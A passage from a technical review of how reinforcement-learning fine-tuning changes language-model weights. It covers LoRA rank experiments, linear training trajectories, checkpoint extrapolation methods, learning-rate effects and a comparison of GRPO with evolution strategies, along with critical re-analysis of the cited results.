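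Rotation or routing alone can produce much of an RL gain. RL raised MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's average accuracy from 9.6% to 49.7%. The starting model scored 36.8% with only the rotation part added, 39.9% with only routing, and 47.3% with both. Each part recovered roughly 70% of the gain, even though the two are orthogonal. Cai and colleagues found the same kind of redundancy when they tested pieces other than the largest.

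One comparison in *GRRR* probably uses the wrong starting model. Qi and colleagues report that SFT and RL changed the weights of the two UniReason models almost identically, with displacements of 0.084 and 0.0825 and a cosine of 0.982 between the rotation parts. They infer that the choice of algorithm hardly affects the weights when data and compute are matched. But they measure both changes by subtracting the weights of Qwen3-14B, which has already been through post-training, whereas Zhu and colleagues list the starting model as Qwen3-14B-Base.

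If the base model is the true start, both differences include the large gap between the two Qwen models. If RL adds almost nothing to this gap and SFT adds a small change at right angles to it, the cosine should be $0.0825/0.084 = 0.982$, which is the reported value. A displacement of 0.0825 would also be hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' finding that 68.3% of weights were unchanged after RL.

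The two papers also give different starting models for SkyRL-Agent-WebResearch-8B, the only other RL model in *GRRR* with a displacement above 0.01. Without these two models, the RL and DPO displacements range from 0.0003 to 0.007.

### Adapters as an experimental test

Developers can also force the change to be low-rank. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the starting weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update:

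$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, the update has rank at most $r$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 1$, LoRA trains 8,192 numbers instead of almost 17 million.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), as cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that LoRA can match full RL training even at rank 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest this works because a small adapter can approximate the changes full RL makes, which are small and lie away from the leading singular directions.

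To test the idea, they compared LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that starts the adapter from the largest singular components of $W_0$ and so trains those directions. They trained both on mathematics for 200 steps, using ranks of 8, 32 and 64 and three learning rates, and repeated the comparison on a Llama model. PiSSA had no clear advantage, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed earlier than LoRA.

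They take this as evidence that RL works badly along the leading directions, but step size could also be the cause. One training step changes the product $BA$ by approximately $\delta B\,A + B\,\delta A$. In LoRA, $B$ starts at zero. In PiSSA, both matrices start at a size set by the largest singular values, so the same learning rate can move the weights much further than in LoRA.

Higher-rank adapters aren't always better. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems, using LoRA at eight ranks.

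| LoRA rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Neither larger batches nor more answers per question kept training at rank 256 from collapsing. With batches of 128 or 256 instead of 64, even the rank-64 runs collapsed, though they also had fewer training steps because each run made a single pass through the data. The Thinking Machines report found no collapse at high rank. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training. Their set-up was also fragile in other ways, since every method failed with a constant learning rate.

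A rank-256 adapter can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can, so the high-rank failures must come from the training process and don't show that RL needs a low-rank update. Kazakov and Javat also tested two adapters that restrict the update in other ways. DoRA trains the size and direction of each column separately, and QuanTA builds the update from a network of small tensors. Both spread the change over many more directions than the collapsed LoRA runs did and remained stable over a wider range of settings. QuanTA's best score, 84.0%, was higher than the best LoRA result.

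Rank-1 LoRA's success shows that a rank-1 update to each matrix can be enough for the tasks tested. Together, these updates still change the network substantially. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with seven matrices each, so putting a rank-1 adapter on every matrix gives 252 separate directions and about 2.7 million trainable parameters.

It doesn't follow that full RL training makes a rank-1 change, just as training a random 1% of the weights doesn't show that full training changes only 1% of them. The stable ranks in the tens are direct evidence that the change usually has a higher rank. An adapter could also reach the same accuracy along directions that full training hardly uses. Checking this requires comparing $BA$ with the $\Delta W$ of a full run from the same starting model.

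## How does the change build up during training?

The share of weights that RL has visibly changed grows during training, but the growth slows. Mukherjee and colleagues compared checkpoints from a PRIME run with the starting model and found that this share rose gradually and began to level off at around 20%. They also used the checkpoints to divide the weights into three groups.

| What the checkpoints show | Share of all weights |
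|---|---|
| Changed, and still different at the end | 20% |
| Changed during training, but back at the starting value by the end | 8% |
| No change at any checkpoint | 72% |

A before-and-after comparison would miss the middle group. The group's size is slightly uncertain because one sentence in the paper puts it at 8.5% of the weights that ever changed, or about 2% of the model, while the paper's summary and plots both put it at about 8% of the whole model.

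At each checkpoint, some weights differed from their starting values but would return to them by the end of training. The share of such weights rose early in training and then fell steadily. Any run would show this rise and fall, because the share is zero at the start, when no weights have changed, and zero at the end by definition. Runs can differ only in how high the share peaks.

A weight in the middle group may not have moved far. In bf16, our earlier weight of 0.02 appears to change once it has moved by 0.000061. If it moves 0.000062 away from its starting value and then back to 0.000060 away, the checkpoints show a change that training later reversed, even though the weight moved back by only 0.000002. The 72% also includes weights that moved without reaching a rounding threshold.

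The plateau near 20% suggests that the weights had almost stopped moving, perhaps because the learning rate was falling or because fewer prompts still produced a useful gradient. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, all of them have moved equally far, and 20% show a change in bf16. If they were moving steadily in one direction, doubling the length of training would move them twice as far, and about 39% would show a change. If they were moving at random, they would go only about 1.4 times as far, but 28% would still show a change.

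Mukherjee and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for over 20 times as many steps as the PRIME run, yet 86% of its weights were unchanged. They conjecture that the length of training affects this share mostly early on. However, the two runs used different models and algorithms, and the unchanged share can fall below 80%. It was only 38% in NV-ProRL, which was trained with prolonged RL.

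Zhu and colleagues looked at steps 240, 720 and 1,200 of an RL run and found that the stripes of changed weights in the attention matrices appeared early and stayed in place. Rounding could also explain this, because the small weights are in nearly the same positions at every checkpoint.

Outputs can change at a different pace from weights. Rajani and colleagues tracked the KL divergence from the starting model across 20 checkpoints per method. It rose early in training under SFT and gradually under GRPO, though the SFT learning rate was 50 times higher. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance the weights move in a given direction, so if they move in a straight line at constant speed, doubling the number of steps quadruples the divergence. A KL curve can therefore start out almost flat even if the weights move at constant speed from the first step.

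### Does each weight follow a straight line?

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether weights change at a constant rate by fitting a straight line to each weight's value over the training steps, using intermediate checkpoints of DeepScaleR. The $R^2$ of each fit is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, and it is 1 if every point lies on the line. The $R^2$ values clustered near 0.8, and over 70% of the weights had an $R^2$ above 0.7. For SFT on the same base model, the values clustered around 0.4.

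The result held for Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and for three RL algorithms. It also held when training started directly from a base model and when plain gradient descent replaced Adam.

An $R^2$ of 0.8 is weaker evidence of a steady trend than it sounds, because a weight that moves up or down at random at every step can also fit a line fairly well. Each of its values is close to the one before. The average $R^2$ of such a random walk against time is about 0.44, a standard result in time-series statistics. The SFT weights are at about this level. The RL weights are well above it, which is evidence that many of them drift steadily in one direction.

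The choice of weights could account for some of the difference. In at least one of their experiments, Wang and colleagues averaged over "active" weights only. Leaving out weights that hardly changed would raise the typical $R^2$, because a random walk that happens to end far from its start looks straighter than average.

They trace the straight paths to noise in the reward, which credits every token in an answer equally. Most of the undeserved rewards and penalties cancel over many answers, and what remains is a push towards patterns that correct answers often share. Their theorem covers the early part of training, when the model is still close to its starting point. There the GRPO gradient is approximately

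$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\; v_R,$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $v_R$ is the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over correct answers from the starting model. The direction $v_R$ is fixed, so the weights keep moving the same way. Their speed isn't fixed, though. As $p$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the factor in front grows from 0.5 to 2, so under plain gradient descent the model would move four times as fast.

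To test the explanation, noise was added to SFT. The median $R^2$ rose from 0.426 to 0.582 with token-level noise and to 0.568 with noise at the level of whole answers. Adding still more noise lowered it again, as expected if the path turns into a random walk. Noise can therefore make training paths straighter, but even the largest increase covered less than half the gap between the SFT value and the typical RL value.

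The model's outputs also changed at a steady rate. Wang and colleagues took a fixed set of answers written by the base model and recorded the log-probability each checkpoint gave to every token. The $R^2$ values again clustered near 0.8. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "earlier" and "alternatively" became less likely.

This is surprising because a network multiplies many changing quantities together. If a layer's weights and inputs both change linearly with the step $t$, its output is

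$$(W_0 + t\,\Delta W)(x_0 + t\,\Delta x) = W_0x_0 + t\,(\Delta W\,x_0 + W_0\,\Delta x) + t^2\,\Delta W\,\Delta x,$$

where $\Delta W$ and $\Delta x$ are the changes per step. The last term bends the path. In the layer they examined, it was small compared with the linear terms, and most of the output's change came from $W_0\,\Delta x$, which carries forward the small changes made in earlier layers.

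### Extrapolating from two checkpoints

If weights move in straight lines, two checkpoints should be enough to predict a later one. With checkpoints at steps $t_0$ and $t_1$, the predicted weights at a later step $t'$ are

$$W_{t'} = W_{t_0} + \beta\,(W_{t_1} - W_{t_0}), \qquad \beta = \frac{t' - t_0}{t_1 - t_0}.$$

Suppose a weight is 0.02000 at step 0 and 0.02006 at step 300, and we want to predict its value at step 900. Then $\beta = 900/300 = 3$, and the prediction is $0.02000 + 3 \times 0.00006 = 0.02018$.

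Suppose that only 0.00004 of the first change was steady drift and the other 0.00002 was chance. By step 900, the drift will have added 0.00012 and the early chance movement will still be 0.00002, so the weight should be near 0.02014. The prediction is too high because extrapolating triples the chance part along with the drift. This error grows the further ahead we extrapolate.

When Wang and colleagues extrapolated from steps 0 and 300 of DeepScaleR, accuracy on AIME 2024 improved up to a target of about step 900 and fell beyond that. To keep extrapolation errors small, they alternated between real training and extrapolation. In each cycle, they trained the model normally for some steps, then applied the average update from those steps a number of times without computing gradients. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

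| Real training steps | Standard RL | RL with extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42.1% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 43.5% | 45.6% |
| 800 | 44.8% | 46.6% |
| 1,200 | 45.9% | 46.8% |

With extrapolation, 400 real steps gave almost the same average as 1,200 steps of standard RL. The paper's headline 6.1-fold speedup is for one target, 38% on AIME 2024. Training in cycles of 20 real and 100 extrapolated steps reached that target after 180 real steps, while standard RL took 1,100.

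The same formula works on the scores that two checkpoints give to each possible next token. This raised the four-benchmark average from 44.8% to 46.7%, but it requires running both checkpoints for every token. The gain in programming is doubtful because the standard RL model in this comparison scored only 17.9% on LiveCodeBench, while those in the table above scored 27% to 29%. Either the model had become worse at programming by that stage or the tests used different settings.

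### AlphaRL

Cai and colleagues' method, AlphaRL, extrapolates only the largest rank-1 piece of each weight matrix's change. At the end of training, this piece alone is enough to reproduce most of the model's accuracy. At each early checkpoint, AlphaRL takes the piece's column pattern and scales it to the size of the whole change. It then fits a linear relation between these vectors and the model's accuracy on MATH-500, uses the fit to find the vector that corresponds to the final accuracy, and combines that vector with the row pattern.

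Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with three algorithms, and AlphaRL was applied after 40% of training. The averages below cover six benchmarks and are recalculated from the individual scores, because some of the printed averages don't match those scores.

| Algorithm | After 40% of training | With AlphaRL | After full training | Remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.2% | 53.3% | 53.4% | 99% |
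| GRPO | 45.3% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 59% |
| RLOO | 46.4% | 48.5% | 51.2% | 44% |

Stopping at 40% makes training 2.5 times shorter, and AlphaRL keeps over 96% of the final performance, according to the abstract. In this table, it keeps between 95% and almost 100%. The checkpoints already had 86% to 91% of the final performance without AlphaRL, so the last column is a better measure of what the extrapolation adds. Earlier predictions are weaker. In the simple poker run, for example, AlphaRL reached a 28% win rate after 20% of training and 59% after 40%, compared with 65% for the fully trained model.

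The set-up also gives AlphaRL information that a developer wouldn't have. It measures accuracy relative to the fully trained model, whose score is unknown until training ends, so a developer would have to guess the target. MATH-500 is also one of the six test benchmarks.

Cai and colleagues conclude that the rank-1 piece grows linearly during training, citing an average $R^2$ of 0.914. This $R^2$ measures how well a linear function of the column pattern fits the checkpoints' accuracies, not how well a straight line fits the piece's growth over training steps. Because the column pattern has thousands of entries and there are few checkpoints, even random vectors would fit almost perfectly.

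To see why, put the vectors from $T$ checkpoints into the rows of a matrix $X$ with $d$ columns, and let $y$ be the list of accuracies, with averages subtracted from both. Their method (partial least squares with one component) weights each entry by how closely it varies with accuracy, so the weights are proportional to $X^\top y$. The resulting score for each checkpoint is proportional to

$$X X^\top y.$$

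If the vectors are random and $d$ is much larger than $T$, the rows are nearly orthogonal and about equally long, so $XX^\top$ approximately rescales $y$ and the scores match the accuracies. The expected $R^2$ is roughly $1/(1 + T/d)$. With $T = 100$ checkpoints and $d = 4{,}096$ entries, it would be about 0.98, higher than the reported average, even though the vectors contain no information about accuracy.

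The smooth, nearly straight paths in the paper's plots don't settle the question either, because the plots were made with t-SNE, which preserves which points are close together but not whether a path is straight. That leaves AlphaRL's performance as the evidence for predictability, and it varied a lot between algorithms.

### One direction for a whole run

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, saved a checkpoint after each of 500 GRPO steps for three Qwen models. For each weight matrix, they flattened the change at every step into a long row of numbers and stacked the rows. The SVD of this stack gives the single direction $v_1$ that best describes the whole path, and each checkpoint's position along it is

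$$c_t = \langle \Delta W_t, v_1 \rangle,$$

the sum of the products of matching entries.

They call this a rank-1 trajectory, meaning that the checkpoints lie close to one line through the space of all possible matrices. This differs from the rank-1 piece in AlphaRL, because the change itself can still have full rank as a matrix. For example, if every checkpoint were the starting matrix plus a growing multiple of the identity matrix, each change would have full rank even though the trajectory would have rank 1.

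For most matrices, a straight line fitted $c_t$ with an $R^2$ above 0.98. RELEX finds $v_1$ from the early checkpoints, fits a line to $c_t$ and extends it to later steps. The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark when RELEX used only the first 75 steps.

| Model | Before RL | RELEX, step 100 | RELEX, step 500 | RELEX, step 750 | RELEX, step 1,000 | Real RL, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
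| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 67.8% | 71.6% | 65.7% | 68.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 79.6% | 85.6% | 82.7% | 73.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 83.7% | 87.0% | 78.3% | 50.4% | 88.5% |

At step 500, the extrapolated models match or nearly match the real ones. However, the models predicted for step 100, only 25 steps past the last checkpoint RELEX used, already had at least 70% of the improvement. Extrapolating from there to step 500 added between 3 and 6 points.

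Predictions for step 1,000 are much less reliable, and using more checkpoints doesn't always help. Extending the window from 75 to 125 steps raised accuracy at step 1,000 to 85.6% for the 8B model but lowered it to 50.9% for the 4B model. A developer would have to test several windows to find one that works.

Extrapolating the raw weights gave 70.7% accuracy for the 1.5B model at step 500, nearly as good as the 71.6% from using $v_1$. Fitting a cubic curve to $c_t$ reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), as cited by Wei and colleagues, argue that movement along the main direction isn't necessarily linear, and train a separate predictor that can follow curved paths.

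### Comparison with a random walk

The extrapolated weights are much further from the real ones than you would expect from the accuracies. For the 1.5B model, Wei and colleagues compared each extrapolated change with the real change at the same step. At step 100, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 and the extrapolated change was 1.26 times as large as the real one. By step 500, the cosine similarity had fallen to 0.35 and the extrapolated change was 2.70 times as large.

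A perfectly straight path would give a cosine of 1 and a size ratio of 1 throughout. To see what a path with no steady direction would give, suppose that every step has the same length and a random direction. In a space with millions of dimensions, random steps are almost orthogonal. The overlap between the changes at steps $s$ and $t$ then comes only from the steps they share, so

$$\langle \Delta W_s, \Delta W_t \rangle \propto \min(s, t).$$

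In the SVD of such a path over $T$ steps, the position along the main direction is known to be proportional to $\sin(\pi t / 2T)$, the rising quarter of a sine wave. A line fits this nearly straight curve with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The last column below shows the results of applying the same steps as RELEX to a random walk.

| Measurement | Wei and colleagues | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ of $c_t$ against training step | above 0.98 for most matrices | 0.96 |
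| Main direction's share of the variation in the top five (one matrix) | 81.4% | 84% |
| Cosine with the real change, step 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Cosine with the real change, step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Size relative to the real change, step 100 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Size relative to the real change, step 500 | 2.70 | 2.47 |

A random walk would give almost the same $R^2$ for $c_t$, so a high $R^2$ is weak evidence that the weights move in a straight line.

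The growth of the real change supports the same conclusion. Between steps 100 and 500, the extrapolated change grows about fivefold because it follows a line that starts near zero. The ratio of its size to that of the real change rises from 1.26 to 2.70, so the real change must have grown only about $5 \times 1.26 / 2.70 \approx 2.3$ times. It would have grown five times if the weights had moved in a straight line at constant speed, and $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$ times if they had followed a random walk.

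During RL, the weights most likely make a small, steady drift that improves the model, along with a larger amount of random movement that has little effect. The movement can't all be random, because random steps wouldn't raise accuracy from 48% to 71%. Other paths could produce similar numbers, such as one that slowly turns or one that slows down as the learning rate falls.

This picture also explains how such inaccurate weights can give accurate answers. At step 500, the part of the extrapolated change in the direction of the real change is about $2.70 \times 0.35 \approx 0.95$ times as long as the real change. The rest is at right angles to the real change and about 2.5 times as long as it. The extrapolated model is therefore about 2.5 times as far from the real RL model as the starting model is, yet it scores the same on MATH as the real RL model. Most of the movement at right angles must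 have little effect on the answers. Extrapolating further enlarges it until it does have an effect, which may be why accuracy collapses at long range.

An extrapolated checkpoint can thus replace a real one when only accuracy matters, but researchers can't use it to find out which weights changed during training, because most of its difference from the starting model comes from changes that didn't happen in the real run.

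It is unclear why Wang and colleagues found much straighter paths for individual weights. Their runs used different data and settings, and selection may have raised their $R^2$ values. Calculating both sets of measurements on one run would help explain the difference. An even simpler check is to plot the size of $\Delta W$ against the number of training steps. When the number of steps doubles, the size should double on a straight path and grow by about 41% on a random walk.

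### Sudden changes and collapse

Most of this evidence comes from runs that improved smoothly. Wei and colleagues, for example, trained each model until its accuracy levelled off. We know less about what the weights do when behaviour changes suddenly.

The weights can follow a fairly straight path while the model gets worse. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.00001, training became less stable and accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped by roughly 30%, but the $R^2$ of the weights, which measures how straight their path is, stayed above 0.7.

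Extrapolation from earlier checkpoints also can't account for a later change in the training recipe, such as the longer answer limit that made R1-Zero's accuracy jump. A researcher would need several checkpoints from each side of the jump to tell whether the weights turned in a new direction or just moved faster along the old one. The cosine between the weight change just before the jump and the weight change just after it would distinguish the two cases, if the checkpoints are far enough apart for the drift to stand out from the random movement.

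## Why does RL move the weights so little?

Developers can use a KL penalty or clipping to hold the model back during RL, but the weights change little even without a penalty. Mukherjee and colleagues used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without these restraints. The run with a KL penalty left 69.8% of the weights unchanged, and the run without one left 68.8% unchanged. Olmo 3's RL training also had no KL penalty, and its RL stages moved the weights by only about a thousandth of their norm.

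The KL penalty has little effect early in training because the policy and the reference are usually the same model when RL begins. The KL divergence is then at its minimum, so its gradient is zero until the policy moves away from the reference.

The clipping in this experiment was gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its size. If clipping shrinks every gradient by the same factor, that factor cancels and Adam takes the same step as it would without clipping.

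This experiment doesn't test ratio clipping, a separate mechanism that stops a token from adding to the gradient once its probability has changed enough. Clipping can't affect the first update after the model writes its answers, because every ratio is still exactly 1, but it could restrain later updates on the same batch.

### Familiar training data

Mukherjee and colleagues think RL moves the weights so little mainly because the model trains on its own answers. It already gives those answers high probability, so learning from them should require little change. To test this outside RL, they compared SFT and DPO on familiar and unfamiliar text.

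| Model | Training method | Familiar text? | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own filtered answers | yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RAFT++ (repeated rounds of the same) | yes | 69.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO after SFT | yes | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | DPO | no | 6.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | no | 7.7% |

The 7.7% figure for Zephyr is doubtful. Shiromani found that Zephyr's DPO stage left 26% of the stored values identical, and the share within a tolerance of 0.00001 can't be lower than the identical share. The 7.7% must come from a different comparison, perhaps one that starts from the model before SFT and so includes SFT's changes.

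The rejection-sampling result is also less surprising than it looks, because SFT on a model's own correct answers begins as a form of RL. Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. Among its correct answers, answer $y$ appears with probability $\pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)/p$, where the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average SFT gradient on these answers is

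$$\sum_y \frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)}{p}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) = \frac{\nabla J}{p},$$

which is the policy gradient divided by $p$. The two methods push the model in the same direction on this prompt until the model has changed enough that the saved answers no longer represent it.

Familiar text doesn't have to produce small Adam steps, though, because Adam's steps stay the same size if every gradient is ten times smaller. The total change could depend instead on whether successive steps point in the same direction. Averaged over answers sampled from the model, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is zero, so training on those answers without a reward or a filter would push the model in no particular direction. Another model's answers may share a style or vocabulary that pushes many steps in the same direction.

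Isolating this effect would require runs with the same learning rate and number of steps. Mukherjee and colleagues report neither for the rejection-sampling and unfamiliar-data runs. A short run at a low learning rate could leave 91% of the weights unchanged regardless of the training text.

### Learning rate and number of steps

Mukherjee and colleagues' main comparison of SFT with RL involved very different learning rates. According to *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), which collected the published rates, Eurus-2 used 0.00002 for SFT and 0.0000005 for RL with PRIME, a 40-fold difference. The SFT stage of Tülu 3 8B used 0.000005, ten times the rate that Mukherjee and colleagues used in their own DPO training of this model.

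Over $T$ Adam steps at learning rate $\eta$, a weight moves about $\eta T$ if its gradients keep the same sign, but only about $\eta\sqrt{T}$ if their signs are random. The table gives the distance after 1,000 steps as a share of a typical weight of 0.02.

| Learning rate | All steps in the same direction | Random steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 5% | 0.16% |
| 0.00002 | 100% | 3.2% |

The RL-Zero runs of Olmo 3 moved the weights by 0.06% to 0.15%, and its SFT stages moved them by about 15%. Those runs had their own learning rates and lengths, so the comparison is rough. But it shows that a low learning rate and poorly aligned steps are together enough to keep the change as small as it is in RL, without any special mechanism that protects the weights.

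Controlled comparisons support the idea that the learning rate matters. In Shiromani's runs, which used equal learning rates, SFT moved the weights only 1.2 to 4.1 times as far as DPO. In Rajani and colleagues' runs, SFT moved them 40 to 50 times as far as GRPO, but SFT's learning rate was also 50 times higher.

The learning rate can't fully explain the difference between SFT and RL. The SFT stage of Tülu 3 70B used a learning rate of 0.000002, only twice that of the PPO run for math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl. Yet the SFT stage left at most 15% of the weights unchanged, while the PPO run left 80.8% unchanged by the same test. The number of steps, how consistently they move the weights in the same direction, and the size of the weights could all contribute. SFT runs can also differ greatly. Wu and colleagues list two SFT models trained on mathematics from the same starting model. One had 12.1%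 of its weights unchanged, and the other, MiniMath, had 60.4%.

GRPO often becomes unstable if developers raise its learning rate to match SFT's. RL uses a lower rate partly because its gradient is a rough estimate, and smaller steps give the errors more chance to average out before they damage the model.

### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues explain the small changes with a theory in three parts, which they call gates. The first limits how much one RL step can change the model's outputs. The second concerns which weights the step changes, and the third is rounding.

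To get from outputs to weights, let $\Delta$ be the weight change in one step, and suppose the KL divergence between the new and old policies is at most $K$. For a small step, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the outputs respond to each direction in weight space. Now assume that every direction the update can take has Fisher information of at least $\mu$. Then $\Delta^\top F\Delta \ge \mu\|\Delta\|^2$, and so

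$$\tfrac12\,\mu\,\|\Delta\|^2 \le K, \qquad \|\Delta\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}.$$

If a model has two weights with Fisher information 100 and 1, a KL limit of 0.005 allows a step of at most $\sqrt{0.01/100} = 0.01$ when only the first weight changes, and 0.1 when only the second does. Zhu and colleagues argue that RL therefore tends to move the weights in directions that affect the outputs less, which they identify with directions away from the leading singular directions. But the KL limit only permits longer steps in those directions and doesn't cause them. Adam doesn't compute the full Fisher matrix, so something else would have to steer the updates that way.

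A limit on $\|\Delta\|$ also limits how far each matrix's singular values shift and its singular directions rotate. For the leading $k$ directions, the largest angle of rotation $\theta_k$ satisfies

$$\sin\theta_k \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}},$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the update. The example matrix in the first section had singular values 3 and 1, and its update had a largest singular value of 0.04. Its leading direction can therefore rotate by at most about 1.1 degrees. The bound is weak where neighbouring singular values are close together.

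The theory doesn't establish that $K$ is small. It compares the RL step with an ideal policy that multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the total to one. With *DeepSeekMath*'s $\beta$ of 0.04, a correct answer's probability grows by a factor of $e^{25}$ relative to a wrong one's. If the model is right half the time, the ideal policy is almost always right, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.69, which is too large for the proof's small-step approximation. A real step covers only a tiny part of this distance because the learning rate is low.

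For runs without a KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues instead derive the limit from ratio clipping, assuming that clipping keeps every probability ratio within its range. In practice, clipping only removes a token's own contribution to the gradient once its ratio has left the range, and updates from other tokens can still move the ratio further out.

The assumption about $\mu$ is stronger still. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured the Fisher information of individual weights in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. For the least sensitive 95% of weights, it averaged about 0.0000019 per token. If $\mu$ has to hold for every direction, it can't be larger than this. Suppose the KL limit is 0.001 per token. The bound is then at least

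$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.001}{0.0000019}} \approx 32.$$

If a model of this size has a root-mean-square weight of about 0.02, its total weight norm is roughly 800. A full RL run that changes the weights by 0.1% therefore moves them a distance of about 0.8. The bound would allow a single step 40 times longer than that.

One could instead apply $\mu$ only to the directions that RL uses. This could make the bound much tighter, but only if those directions are sensitive, which fits poorly with the claim that RL tends to use insensitive ones.

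Even a tight limit on each step would not necessarily keep the total change small. A thousand steps in the same direction can add up to a thousand times the limit. In a run without a KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues found that divergence from the starting model rose steadily.

Their causal test was the rotation experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, in which the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the altered layers. If $V$ is the output of the value matrix and $W_O$ is the output projection, they replaced $V$ with $VR$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R$, where $R$ is a rotation. Leaving out the attention step, which doesn't affect the argument, the new output is

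$$(VR)(W_O R)^\top = V R R^\top W_O^\top = V W_O^\top,$$

the same as before.

This test measures where the changes fall, not how large they are, and it measures location poorly because the rotation mixes the weights along each row. Under plain gradient descent, the rotated matrix would receive the update $\Delta W R$, which has the same norm as the original update and the same effect on the model, but its largest entries would usually be in different positions. A better comparison would undo the rotation before matching positions. If the updates then agreed, RL would have made the same change in both models. Comparing the updates' norms would also show whether rotation affects how far the weights move under Adam, whose updates depend on the choice of coordinates.

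### A method that moves the weights much further

Evolution strategies can train a model on the same rewards as RL without using gradients. At each step, the algorithm makes $N$ copies of the model and adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to all the weights of each copy. It scores the copies' answers and moves the model towards the noise patterns that scored well:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N Z_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

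where $Z_i$ is the standardized score of copy $i$ and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared this method with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained the model on four tasks in turn, with 200 prompts per task and no KL penalty. The table gives accuracy on the task just learned and the norm of the total weight change since the start of training.

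| Task just learned | Accuracy, evolution strategies | Accuracy, GRPO | Weight change, evolution strategies | Weight change, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 74.5% | 69.2% | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 71.7% | 69.8% | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 74.9% | 64.5% | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a text) | 87.5% | 89.8% | 173.0 | 1.84 |

Evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO for broadly similar accuracy. GRPO's chemistry score varied widely between random seeds, and GRPO did better than this version of evolution strategies when each method trained on chemistry alone, so the large gap in chemistry accuracy may not reflect a consistent difference between the methods. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that evolution strategies moved the weights about a thousand times as far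 as GRPO after 500 steps on a smaller Qwen model.

Most of the extra distance comes from random movement. With only 30 noisy copies, the average of the noise patterns is still mostly noise, and it changes all the weights. If rewards had no influence at all, the expected distance after $T$ steps with $d$ weights would be

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{Td}{N}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.00075$, 100 steps and four billion weights, the formula gives 86.6, close to the 87.3 in the table. After 400 steps it gives 173.2, and the table has 173.0. Under Hoy and colleagues' simplest model of the rewards, less than a hundred-millionth of each step's squared length lies along the gradient.

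The hundredfold ratio therefore depends on the settings. Using four times as many copies would halve the random movement, and lowering $\alpha$ would reduce it proportionally. The GRPO runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, which is high for RL, so a more typical rate could have made the ratio larger.

GRPO and evolution strategies both learned from rewards on the model's own answers, but only GRPO made a small change to the weights. Learning from such rewards therefore doesn't always keep the weights close to their starting values. The familiar-data explanation could still hold for methods that follow gradients, because evolution strategies never compute the gradient of an answer's probability.

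They also show that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small weight change. On Countdown, the divergence from the starting model averaged 0.21 for evolution strategies and 0.38 for GRPO, even though evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far. If all directions had been equally sensitive, moving that much farther would have multiplied the divergence by about 7,600. Most directions must have very low Fisher information, which is why the $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$ bound is so loose.

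GRPO moved the weights a total distance of only 1.00. Spread evenly over four billion weights, that is about 0.000016 per weight, less than two steps at the peak learning rate. If Hoy and colleagues used Adam, as is usual, most of the steps must have been much smaller than the learning rate, cancelled each other out, or been lost to rounding. When Hoy and colleagues moved the model further in GRPO's direction, accuracy fell quickly, which may be one reason higher learning rates are risky.

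### Fisher information and gradient size

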